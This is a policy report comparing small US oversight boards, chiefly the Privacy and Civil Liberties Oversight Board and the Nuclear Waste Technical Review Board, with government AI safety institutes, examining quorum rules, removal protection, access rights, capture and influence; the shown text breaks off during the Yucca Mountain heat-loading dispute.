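# Lessons from small oversight boards for AI safety institutes

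## What these boards and AI safety institutes are

An oversight board is a small public body that reviews the work of agencies or firms within a mandate set by law. The United States has run such boards for decades. They investigate train crashes and chemical explosions, check plans for storing nuclear waste, and review government surveillance. An AI safety institute is a much newer kind of government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have or are building one.

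Small oversight boards and AI safety institutes both rely on a few dozen experts, or a few hundred at most, to judge much larger and richer organizations that they mostly cannot command. For example, the Department of Energy does not have to obey the board that reviews its nuclear waste plans, and OpenAI does not have to hold back a model because a British tester found a flaw in it. The experts can examine what they are given access to and publish what they find. What happens next depends on other people and, to a surprising degree, on legal details such as how many members must be present for a vote.

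### How a US board is built

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) checks the U.S. government's counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. It is a useful example because its statute, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, sets out nearly every standard part of an oversight board.

The board has five seats, one for a full-time chair. The president appoints the members and the Senate must confirm them. Congress told presidents to choose members for their expertise and "without regard to political affiliation", but in the same sentence limited any one party to three seats. The limit doesn't require a president to fill the other two. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* found some form of party balancing at 23 of the 33 full-time federal boards and commissions, and nine bodies operating with no opposition-party member.

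Empty seats matter because a board needs a quorum, a minimum number of participating members, to act formally. PCLOB's quorum is three. Three members of the president's party can therefore run it alone, but if one of them then resigns, the board loses its quorum. Former member Travis LeBlanc told Hendrix, in *Watching the Watchers*, that without a quorum the board "is unable to conduct business at the board level". Staff and remaining members can still do some work, referred to here as sub-quorum operation. In 2018 Congress slightly expanded what they can do. Any number of members may now confer in private, and if the chair's seat is empty, the other members can hire staff by unanimous vote.

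Terms last six years, and boards usually stagger them so that seats open one at a time and no president can replace everyone at once. Until 2022, PCLOB's terms started on fixed dates, which kept them staggered. A member who took a seat two years into its term served only the remaining four. Congress then changed the rule so that each term starts on the day of appointment. A slow confirmation no longer shortens a term, but the stagger now depends on when presidents make appointments. If three members join in the same month, their terms will expire in the same month.

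Under a holdover rule, PCLOB members may stay for up to one year after their terms end if no successor has arrived. The older rule limited this to 60 days while Congress was in session, unless the president had already sent the Senate a nomination.

PCLOB's statute has no removal protection, a legal rule that the president may dismiss a member only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Without it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026), a fixed term "might inhibit, but not prevent" a dismissal. The research service found protection clauses in the laws of 16 of the 33 full-time bodies, while the Partnership for Public Service counts 17. The research service's list includes the Chemical Safety Board and the National Transportation Safety Board, but not PCLOB or the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The section on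 legal force covers how much protection such a clause gives after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Federal funding in the US takes two steps. An authorization creates a program and sets its limits, and an appropriation, usually yearly, provides the money. Congress authorized $5 million for PCLOB in fiscal 2008, rising to $10 million in 2011, and since then has authorized "such sums as may be necessary" without specifying an amount. The board's actual budget each year is whatever Congress appropriates.

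### Four grades of power, and the separate matter of access

Boards differ most in what happens after they reach a finding.

| Grade | Effect of a finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory power | The recipient may ignore it | PCLOB advises against a counterterrorism proposal, and the agency may go ahead anyway |
| Duty to respond | The recipient must accept or reject it, with reasons, by a deadline | The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer a National Transportation Safety Board recommendation in writing |
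| Legal trigger | A law attaches consequences to it automatically | Most US health insurers must fully cover preventive services that an expert task force rates A or B |
| Binding power | The body itself orders, forbids, licenses or fines | The Consumer Product Safety Commission sets standards that manufacturers must meet |

One body can hold several of these powers at once, for different purposes. Advice can also have consequences for whoever ignores it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) gives non-binding advice, but it must report to Congress and the president at least twice a year and list each proposal the government adopted against its advice.

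Giving a board more power does not make it more independent. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has binding power, five seats, and rules that require party balance and protect commissioners from removal. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democrats, and a Republican later resigned. According to the Partnership for Public Service, a single acting chairman now exercises the whole commission's authority.

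A body can have a strong right to see records and almost no power to act, so access rights need separate treatment. PCLOB comes close to this. It may see any relevant executive branch record, including classified ones, but not information on covert action. If an agency refuses, the board reports the refusal to the agency's head, who must then provide what the board judges necessary. Its access to private parties' records is much weaker. To get documents from a company, a majority of members must ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. The Attorney General has 30 days to issue it or explain in writing why not, and must notify the House and Senate judiciary committees of any refusal. Even this small duty to respond is more than most AI safety institutes are owed.

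### The spread of AI safety institutes

Governments founded these institutes because they had few staff who could examine a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) and were relying on what developers told them. Britain moved first, setting up a taskforce in April 2023. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then secured commitments from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let the taskforce test models before release. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park, and the US announced its own institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU followed, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that people were calling this the "Bletchley effect". At a second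 summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to support such institutes and connect them.

AI safety institutes test models before and after release for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also research how to do this testing, which is still an immature science. They write guidance and share what they learn with each other. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped this work into research, standards and international coordination. It noted that the standards work ranged from voluntary procedures in Japan and the US to standards that feed into regulation in the EU.

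*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists eleven governments with AI safety institutes as of September 2026: the EU, Britain, the US, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France and Kenya. "Institute" is a loose term for some of them. The EU's is part of the AI Office, which is a regulator. In announcing its institute, Australia's government gave it the job of ensuring that AI companies comply with Australian law (Information Age, *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*).

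Germany is the newest country to set up an AI safety institute. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create one, which for now is "virtual" and draws on staff at the federal cybersecurity office and the network regulator. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, describe its mandate as purely non-regulatory. German interest groups want it clearly separate from regulators so that developers will trust it.

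Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026, the Associated Press was calling the US body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Below, "CAISI" refers to the US body, though Canada's institute uses the same abbreviation.

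The British and American institutes have hardly any legal structure compared with the boards above. Each has a director inside a government department rather than a board, so it has no quorum to lose, no staggered terms and no party balance. In April 2026, CAISI's director was fired after only days in the job. CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget and the same amount Congress authorized for PCLOB in 2011.

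### Access by consent

Companies voluntarily provide most of what these institutes see. The British institute has the best access by most accounts, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to compel a developer to share a model. The US framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House completed in the summer of 2026, is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act.

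In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had examined them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1. Access resumed after 17 days. The interruption came from US government pressure, not a dispute between the companies and the institute, and no British law prevented it.

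*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no one is required to tell Parliament or the public when a lab declines to give the British institute a model before release. In the PCLOB's case, two congressional committees at least learn of a refused subpoena.

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such calls are not binding, and the next declaration, in November, was softer.

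### The international network in late 2026

The institutes' international network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India has an institute but is not a member, and Germany intends to join. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government is its coordinator.

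Its main product so far is its members' first joint best-practice guidance, which they completed at a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the guidance. It is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, and draw out a model's full ability so that a test does not understate it.

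*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal", citing US withdrawal from joint testing. That seems a little harsh, since CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and NIST (2026) claims a good share of the emerging consensus as its own work. The members share testing methods, but the arrangement gives no country a right to another's results.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November 2026, published by the Government of the Netherlands, does little to change this. It recognizes the network's role in making evaluations more comparable. Nine heads of state or government signed it, along with nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Only four of the network's ten members signed (Canada, France, Japan and the UK), and the US did not. The developers promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and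 consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which means their support is voluntary.

### Influence and capture

Influence here means the extent to which a body's findings change what others decide. It differs from output (reports, tests, staff) and from survival, since a board can publish steadily for thirty years without changing any decision. According to the AI Security Institute, the French institute similarly advises evaluators with few resources to start by establishing what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

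Three measures recur in the sections below, and each has a flaw.

- **Recommendations acted on.** These are easy to count, and boards often publish the counts. A board can raise its score by asking for easy things, though, and some recipients would have made the change anyway.
- **Decisions visibly changed.** A project stops, a rule changes, or a company delays a release, and the record ties it to the finding. This is the best evidence and the rarest.
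- **Information others came to rely on.** Courts, legislators, journalists or other testers use the body's work as their starting point. Several other national institutes, for instance, use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software. Mere citation is weaker. Wählisch observes that companies can mention government testing in their model reports without disclosing what the testers found or what the company did about it.

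An oversight body is captured when it loses its independent judgment because someone else controls its members, agenda or findings. Those in control may be officials the body ought to judge independently (political capture) or the firms it reviews (industry capture). Wählisch sees AI institutes as open to both. An institute that criticizes a developer too forcefully may lose access to its next model, and a new government can change an institute's mission, as the Trump administration did when it renamed the US institute and shifted its focus toward national security and American competitiveness.

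Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the center will mute its findings in deference to the tech industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

However, protecting a body from companies can conflict with protecting it from politicians. Fixed terms, party balance and removal protection guard against political interference, but not against a company that can stop cooperating. A legal right to see the model would address that problem, but if a minister or an attorney general enforces the right, the body depends on the people from whom it may need independence.

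### The cases

The next four sections cover five US boards, chosen because they are small expert bodies with technical subjects and have existed long enough to leave a record. Most of them cannot order anyone to do anything. They differ in the features that AI institutes would have to choose between. PCLOB has wide access to government records and has repeatedly lost its quorum. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board gives scientific advice to a single department. The Chemical Safety Board investigates private companies, which makes it the closest match for a body that tests AI firms' products. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the National Transportation Safety Board both make recommendations that a cabinet secretary has to answer. The report then covers CAISI and the British institute, which have almost no legal powers, and the EU's AI Office, which has the powers of a regulator.

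This selection is biased in two ways. All five boards are American, and a president who dismisses members poses a different risk from a British minister who reorganizes a department. The selection also favors bodies that lasted. It omits Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which gave lawmakers expert advice on technology until they cut off its funding in 1995.

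## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

PCLOB became an independent agency in January 2008 and has lacked a quorum for nearly nine of the nineteen years since. When it had a quorum, it helped end a mass surveillance program, and its reports became standard references for courts and Congress.

### From the White House to independence

In July 2004, the 9/11 Commission recommended an executive branch board to protect civil liberties as counterterrorism powers grew. President George W. Bush created one by executive order the next month. The order named twenty officials as members and no outsiders. The Deputy Attorney General chaired the board, and its members included the general counsels of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), so many of the reviewers already worked for the agencies under review.

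Congress created PCLOB itself that December, with five members from outside government. But it placed the board in the Executive Office of the President, where members served at the president's pleasure. They sent Congress their first annual report in the spring of 2007, after White House officials had made more than 200 edits to the draft. One edit removed a passage about programs that intelligence officials themselves had considered potentially problematic. Lanny Davis, the board's only Democrat, resigned in protest that May. The White House regarded the editing as routine, which was at least consistent with the organization chart, since the report came from one of its own offices. (The same problem could arise from CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House, which a later section covers.)

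In August 2007 Congress made the board a separate agency and required Senate confirmation for all five members. It also directed the board to include dissenting members' views in its reports and to publish as much as secrecy rules allow.

The law ended the old members' terms on January 30, 2008, and Congress told the president and the Senate to appoint new ones "in a timely manner". The appointments took four and a half years. Congress had staggered the first terms at two, three, four, five and six years, all starting in January 2008, so three of the five expired before any new member took office.

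In August 2012 the Senate confirmed four members of the board but no chair. Only the chair could hire staff, so for another nine months the board had a quorum but could not appoint an executive director. David Medine became chair at the end of May 2013. About a week later, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA.

### The telephone records report

The first document published from Edward Snowden's leak was a secret court order that required part of Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls every day. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. A group of senators asked the board to investigate the NSA's phone records program, and on January 23, 2014 it concluded,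 by three votes to two, that the program was unlawful and should end.

Medine, James Dempsey and Patricia Wald made up the majority. Most of their argument came from the text of Section 215:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- If nearly every call in the country counts as relevant, the word "relevant" no longer limits anything.
- The section covers records that already exist, and the court was ordering companies to hand over new ones every day.
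- Congress gave this power to the FBI, and the NSA was the agency collecting the records.

The majority also reviewed the government's classified success stories and found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. Like a series of judges, they thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable, and they would have kept the program with tighter limits.

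In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215. The act also adopted two of the board's other ideas: a panel of outside lawyers who can argue before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that oversees such programs, and publication of that court's important opinions.

The board deserves some of the credit for this, though probably not most of it. A separate panel appointed by President Obama had recommended ending the NSA's bulk storage of phone records in December 2013. Obama announced his own plan to move away from the program six days before the board published its report, although its members had already briefed him. He then ignored the board's main advice, to stop the program, and the government kept renewing the court orders until late 2015. Congress acted when it did because Section 215 was due to expire on June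 1, 2015. Less than a month before that date, a federal appeals court in New York had ruled the program illegal. The court drew on the board's report, which is the clearest evidence of the board's influence here.

Under the replacement program, phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for particular ones. In February 2020 the board reported that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and had given the FBI unique information only twice. The NSA had already shut it down, so the board was mostly explaining a decision that others had made.

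### Two reports on Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was a harder case because the program clearly produced useful intelligence. Congress added the section in 2008 to let the government make US phone and internet companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The surveillance court approved the overall rules once a year. An American's emails to a target would also end up in the database, and analysts could then search it using that American's name or email address. These searches, which officials call U.S. person queries, have been the main point of dispute ever since.

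In July 2014 all five members concluded that the core of the program was lawful and valuable. The board had seen about 20 cases in which the program helped an existing investigation and 30 in which it started a new one, according to The Verge Today's *Oversight board that condemned NSA phone surveillance says PRISM is legal*. The board made ten recommendations, including that NSA and CIA analysts write down their reasons before searching for an American, that the court receive samples of those searches, and that the agencies publish more of their rules.

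By February 2016, the board counted all 22 recommendations from its two 2014 reports as at least partly adopted or being adopted. Its Section 702 recommendations were mostly for better documentation, which makes this record less impressive. In one of them, the board asked the NSA for measures that would show how many Americans' messages the program was collecting, but the government has still not published an estimate. Two members, Medine and Wald, wanted a judge to approve each search of the program's data for an American, but the other three did not join them.

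The members had also agreed in 2014 that the program would be a poor tool for monitoring American political activists. The FBI has since admitted improperly searching the data for people involved in the January 6 Capitol riot and people arrested in the 2020 racial justice protests (Nextgov, *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 2026).

By September 2023 the board had new members, and a majority, Chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, recommended that Congress require the surveillance court to approve individual searches for Americans. Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno dissented, and the Biden White House called the idea unworkable.

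Congress renewed the program for two years in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The Act requires FBI staff to get approval before searching the program's data for an American, the Justice Department to audit every such search, and an outside lawyer to take part in the court's annual review. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report covered below, the FBI had introduced many of these checks itself between 2021 and 2023, and Congress codified and extended them. The Act also widened the program by adding drug trafficking as a subject and requiring new kinds of companies to cooperate.

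Congress accepted checks inside the executive branch, but a House amendment to require a warrant from a judge failed on a tie, 212–212. Privacy advocates had wanted a warrant rule for years before the board's majority endorsed one, so it is hard to infer from the close vote how many votes the board changed.

### The quorum lapses

PCLOB has lacked a quorum four times, and for two other periods it had a quorum but no chair.

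| Period | Members | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to August 2012 | None | Everything |
| August 2012 to May 2013 | Four, no chair | Hiring |
| July 2016 to January 2017 | Four, no chair | Hiring |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | Two at first, later one | New projects and board reports, and hiring until Congress changed the rule in January 2018 |
| Mid-2021 to early 2022 | Two | New projects and board reports |
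| Since January 27, 2025 | One | New projects, board reports and board advice |

Most of these lapses happened because terms ran out, members took other jobs, and presidents and the Senate were slow to replace them. The president can't fill vacancies temporarily, because the federal law on acting officials does not apply to the board.

Members and staff have learned to work around the deadlines. With Dempsey and Wald due to leave in January 2017, the board rushed to finish a "deep dive" on the CIA and an assessment of an Obama directive on how agencies handle personal information, according to staff emails in The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). Federal News Network reported that during the 2021 lapse, the American Civil Liberties Union and 18 other groups urged President Biden to fill three seats because the two remaining members could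 not start new work.

### The October 2024 policy

On October 23, 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, the board adopted rules for operating the next time it lost its quorum. PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024) replaced several older memos, the first from January 2017.

When the board lacks a quorum, staff may keep working on any project it opened while it had one, including by requesting documents, interviewing officials and taking public testimony. They can also publish the result as a "Staff Report" if the remaining members approve unanimously and the report makes clear that no quorum voted on it. Remaining members can hire staff, advise the government and testify to Congress as individuals, even if only one is left.

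Nobody may issue advice or a report in the name of the board, and nobody may ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. Two less obvious losses are worth noting:

- **Access gets weaker.** Staff can no longer take a refused request to the agency's head. The board's general counsel has to settle the dispute with counterparts at the agency instead.
- **The record of ignored advice stops.** In place of the board's regular report to Congress, staff send a short note explaining that the board has no quorum and can't file one.

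If the last member leaves, staff lose the power to publish oversight reports. An acting director can run the office, sign contracts under $500,000 and accept staff on loan from other agencies, but can't speak for the agency on its mission.

These rules solve a problem from earlier lapses, which left half-finished projects with no clear way to publish them. Requiring unanimous approval makes sense when two members of different parties remain. But when only one member is left, that person alone decides what gets published.

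### One member

In January 2025 the new Trump administration asked the board's three Democrats, Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc, to resign. They refused, and the president dismissed them on January 27. Franklin's term had only two days left, but LeBlanc's had three years (Privacy Daily, *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action*, 2025). The White House gave no cause for the dismissals (James, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). LeBlanc and Felten sued, and the section on legal force discusses their case and *Trump v. Slaughter*.

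One seat was already empty, so Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term, became the only member. She argued that the work would go on. At a conference that February, she said the October policy put the board in a stronger position than in any earlier lapse. She also had a fair point about precedent, since the staff had still published recommendations during the previous lapse, when the two remaining members were both Democrats.

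The agency also kept its funding and most of its operations. Its budget was about $13.7 million in fiscal 2025, more than CAISI gets, and a federal ethics inspection in March 2026 counted 26 full-time employees. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page lists a steady run of speeches, op-eds and staff reports, as well as a December 2025 public forum on "debanking", meaning banks closing customers' accounts. Trump had signed an executive order on debanking four months earlier.

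Williams's term expired on January 29, 2026. Under the one-year holdover rule, she can stay until January 29, 2027, unless the Senate confirms her for another term. If nobody has taken a seat by then, the board will have no members for the first time since 2012.

### The April 2026 staff report

The hardest test of the sub-quorum policy came on April 2, 2026, when the staff published their report on Section 702. The program was due to expire on April 20. The report met the policy's conditions because the board had authorized the project in December 2024, when it still had a quorum.

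The staff concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that the 2024 reforms seemed to be working. They reported that 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained information from the program. They found that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans between April and November 2024 had followed the rules. The number of those searches fell about 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025.

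The figures appear sound, but the staff presented them in a way that favors the program. The Daily Brief number measures how often the program contributes, not how much its contributions mattered. The FBI's searches fell to 5,518 in 2024 and then rose by about a third in 2025, but the report's executive summary leaves out that rise by comparing 2025 only with 2023. The summary does disclose that searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The staff had outside support on compliance, where the Justice Department's inspector general and the surveillance court had both seen improvement in 2025.

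The staff also worried that the FBI might now be searching too little, a striking concern for a privacy watchdog. They cited paperwork, "audit fatigue" and agents' fear of punishment for mistakes, and warned that the bureau could miss threats as a result. Their key findings did not revisit the 2023 majority's call for court approval, from which Williams had dissented.

Critics mostly objected to the report's authorship. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", and Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union argued nobody should take it seriously. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, said Williams was calling for more warrantless spying on Americans. A PCLOB spokesperson replied that the board was producing professional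 staff reports under rules that a board with a quorum had adopted.

That reply is accurate, but it doesn't answer the main objection. The policy required a disclaimer so that readers could tell a staff report from a board report, and the report has one in its first footnote. But the body text uses phrases like "PCLOB assesses" throughout. On the day of publication, Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump’s Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026) attributed the 63% figure to the board and described the board as independent and bipartisan. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), on a blog written mostly by law professors, did call it a staff report, and welcomed it as a strong case for renewal. The footnote did little to protect the reputation that earlier boards had built.

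The staff report doesn't seem to have influenced Congress much. Lawmakers postponed the deadline and then let Section 702 lapse on June 12. Collection continues anyway because existing court approvals stay valid until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The current approval runs until March 2027 (Rijo, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, 2026).

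Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress in November 2026 to restore FISA Section 702, and that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were also pushing for renewal before the new Congress arrives. The debate is still largely about whether searches for Americans should require a warrant, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If the debate continues into February, PCLOB may have no member left who can approve a report on it.

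A later staff report shows that the one-member board can criticize an agency. It found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigor and does little to direct resources. However, criticizing an agency's management is much safer than finding that a surveillance program is illegal.

### The data-transfer agreement with Europe

PCLOB's most unusual source of influence is a trade arrangement. EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down data agreements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. Thousands of companies need such an agreement to move customer and employee data across the Atlantic.

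To get a third data-transfer arrangement with the EU, President Biden signed Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. It limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and it created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Biden couldn't order PCLOB, an independent agency, to do anything, so he encouraged it to check that the intelligence agencies had changed their procedures and to review the complaints process every year. The European Commission relied on these arrangements when it approved the EU–US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023.

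The European Commission had already asked the United States in 2017, when PCLOB had no quorum, to fill the vacancies and publish the board's assessment of the Obama directive. The Senate confirmed three members in October 2018, the month of the next joint review, and the board released the assessment within days. The timing might be a coincidence, but this is the only case in PCLOB's history where an outside party with economic leverage asked for the board's seats to be filled.

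That leverage did not prevent the 2025 dismissals. LeBlanc warned soon afterwards that they would damage relations with Europe over privacy. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, was already challenging the framework in the EU's General Court. The court upheld it on September 3, 2025 (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). It judged the Commission's decision on the facts of July 2023, when PCLOB had all its powers, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the framework is still adequate with one member on the board. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice that autumn.

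The dispute has since widened to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework. After *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened the commission's independence in June 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling had major implications for those transfers. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials running the framework on both sides rejected that view at a conference in November. These officials have an interest in preserving the framework, but so far no court has contradicted them.

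PCLOB has kept up at least part of its European role. It published a review of the agencies' new procedures in September 2025, eight months after losing its quorum. In July 2026, Williams met the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, to discuss the board's continuing work under the order. Under the October 2024 policy, staff can't publish further reviews after she leaves unless a new member has arrived to approve them.

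## The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board

The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (NWTRB) checks the science behind the Department of Energy's plans for storing and burying nuclear waste. It fell to one member in July 2025, less than six months after PCLOB did. Congress never set a quorum for the NWTRB, so that member has kept sending advice in the board's name. PCLOB's rules forbid a lone member from doing this.

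### Eleven part-time scientists

Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and since 1982 US law has provided for the government to bury it deep underground. In December 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study a single site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, although the state had not volunteered. The same law created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board to review the department's work. In its strategic plan for 2004 to 2009, the board wrote that Congress wanted independent review because it was "crucial for public acceptance" of decisions about nuclear waste.

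The statute, *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board* in the US Code, gives the board eleven seats. The president can fill them only with people nominated by the National Academy of Sciences, a private society that advises the government. The Academy must nominate at least two people for each vacancy and choose them solely for their distinguished records in science or engineering. It can't nominate anyone who works for the department, its national laboratories or its waste contractors. The statute doesn't limit how many members can belong to one party. The Senate doesn't vote on appointments (ExchangeMonitor, *Biden appoints slate of new members to Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board*, 2024).

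The president can reject the National Academy of Sciences' nominees to the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board but can't appoint anyone who isn't on the Academy's list. Congress also asked presidents to choose experts for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), but let them decide who qualifies. The Academy has a weaker role at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where under the US Code it only keeps a list to "assist the President".

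Members serve four-year terms, work part time and are paid by the day. The chair can hire up to ten professional staff. Since 1995 a holdover rule has let members stay after their terms end until a successor takes office. The rule has been useful. During President Trump's first term, a year passed with no apparent movement to fill vacant and expired seats, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board Still Waiting for New Members*.

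The Department of Energy and its contractors must give the board the records it needs, including drafts, subject to other laws. The board can only advise. It reports at least twice a year to Congress and the Secretary of Energy, and the Secretary has no duty to respond.

The board's statute doesn't protect members from removal or set a quorum. It lets either the chair alone or a majority of members request documents and call hearings. Congress probably let the chair act alone for convenience.

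The board must close within a year of the day the department starts burying waste in a repository, an unusual end date because it depends on the department's progress. The law gave the president 90 days to appoint members, but President Reagan appointed the first eight in January 1989, about ten months after the deadline.

### How to explore the mountain

To find out whether Yucca Mountain could hold waste safely, the department had to dig into it. It first planned to sink shafts by drilling and blasting, while the board favored ramps and mechanical excavation. By 1992 the department had changed its plans. According to *Tunnel boring machine applications*, a conference paper from that year, engineers had designed the ramps and main tunnels for a boring machine, which leaves a more stable opening that needs less support. Contractors eventually bored a tunnel 7.8 kilometers long and 7.6 meters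 wide, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

The timing fits the board's advice, but the board doesn't deserve all the credit. Around 1990, when its members had been in office for little more than a year, a research program was already testing how well machines could cut the mountain's rock. *Mechanical Excavator Performance in Yucca Mountain Tuffs*, by Ozdemir and Marmen, describes a four-phase effort that focused mainly on boring machines. The board most likely added support for engineers who were already moving toward machine excavation.

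The board was still unhappy with the overall plan. In *Underground Exploration and Testing at Yucca Mountain* (1993), it acknowledged the department's many improvements but found no strategy connecting the digging to the questions the digging was supposed to answer. It also asked for a panel of outside engineers and for underground heating tests to resume as soon as possible. According to a local account, *DOE Lacks Overall Strategy, Says Technical Board*, board members thought the department could do all this without slowing the project.

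Spent fuel gives off heat for centuries, and nobody knew how water in the surrounding rock would behave as it boiled away, condensed and drained back. So in 1992 the board called for long experiments with heaters in the same type of rock. By 1999 the department was running a large one, but its main results were still several years away, and the department planned to decide in 2001 whether to recommend the site. In addition, more than 70 percent of the planned repository would lie in rock whose properties might differ significantly from those at the test site.

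The department would have needed heat data for its license application anyway, so the board mainly helped by pressing for the data early. Even so, the test came too late to inform the decision for which it mattered most.

### Whether heat would corrode the containers

The second dispute, over how hot the repository should be, lasted for most of the board's first two decades. The department wanted a hot one. It argued that if the buried waste kept the nearby rock above the boiling point of water for 300 to 1,000 years, the containers would stay dry and little could corrode them or carry radioactive material away. The board raised doubts in its first report, in March 1990. A cooler repository would need more space or older fuel, but its behavior would be easier to predict.

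The board's statements on the subject, which it collected in *The Board's Views on "Thermal Loading"* (2003), are repetitive. In 1992 it wrote that the department had assumed high heat "regardless of the disposal environment" and without a firm scientific basis. In a March 1999 letter it asked for "true alternatives" to the existing design, including a cool, ventilated one.

The department's contractor studied six designs that year, with peak tunnel-wall temperatures ranging from below boiling to more than 225°C. It recommended one that would reach about 160°C. On July 9, before the department had decided whether to accept the recommendation, the board wrote to Lake Barrett, the acting head of the waste program. Its comments drew partly on draft material from the contractor's study, which the board had the right to see before the work was finished. The board objected that the contractor hadn't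 stated the value judgments behind its choice, so outsiders couldn't check it. It also thought the technical basis for any design above boiling was too weak, and noted that more ventilation would bring most of those designs below boiling.

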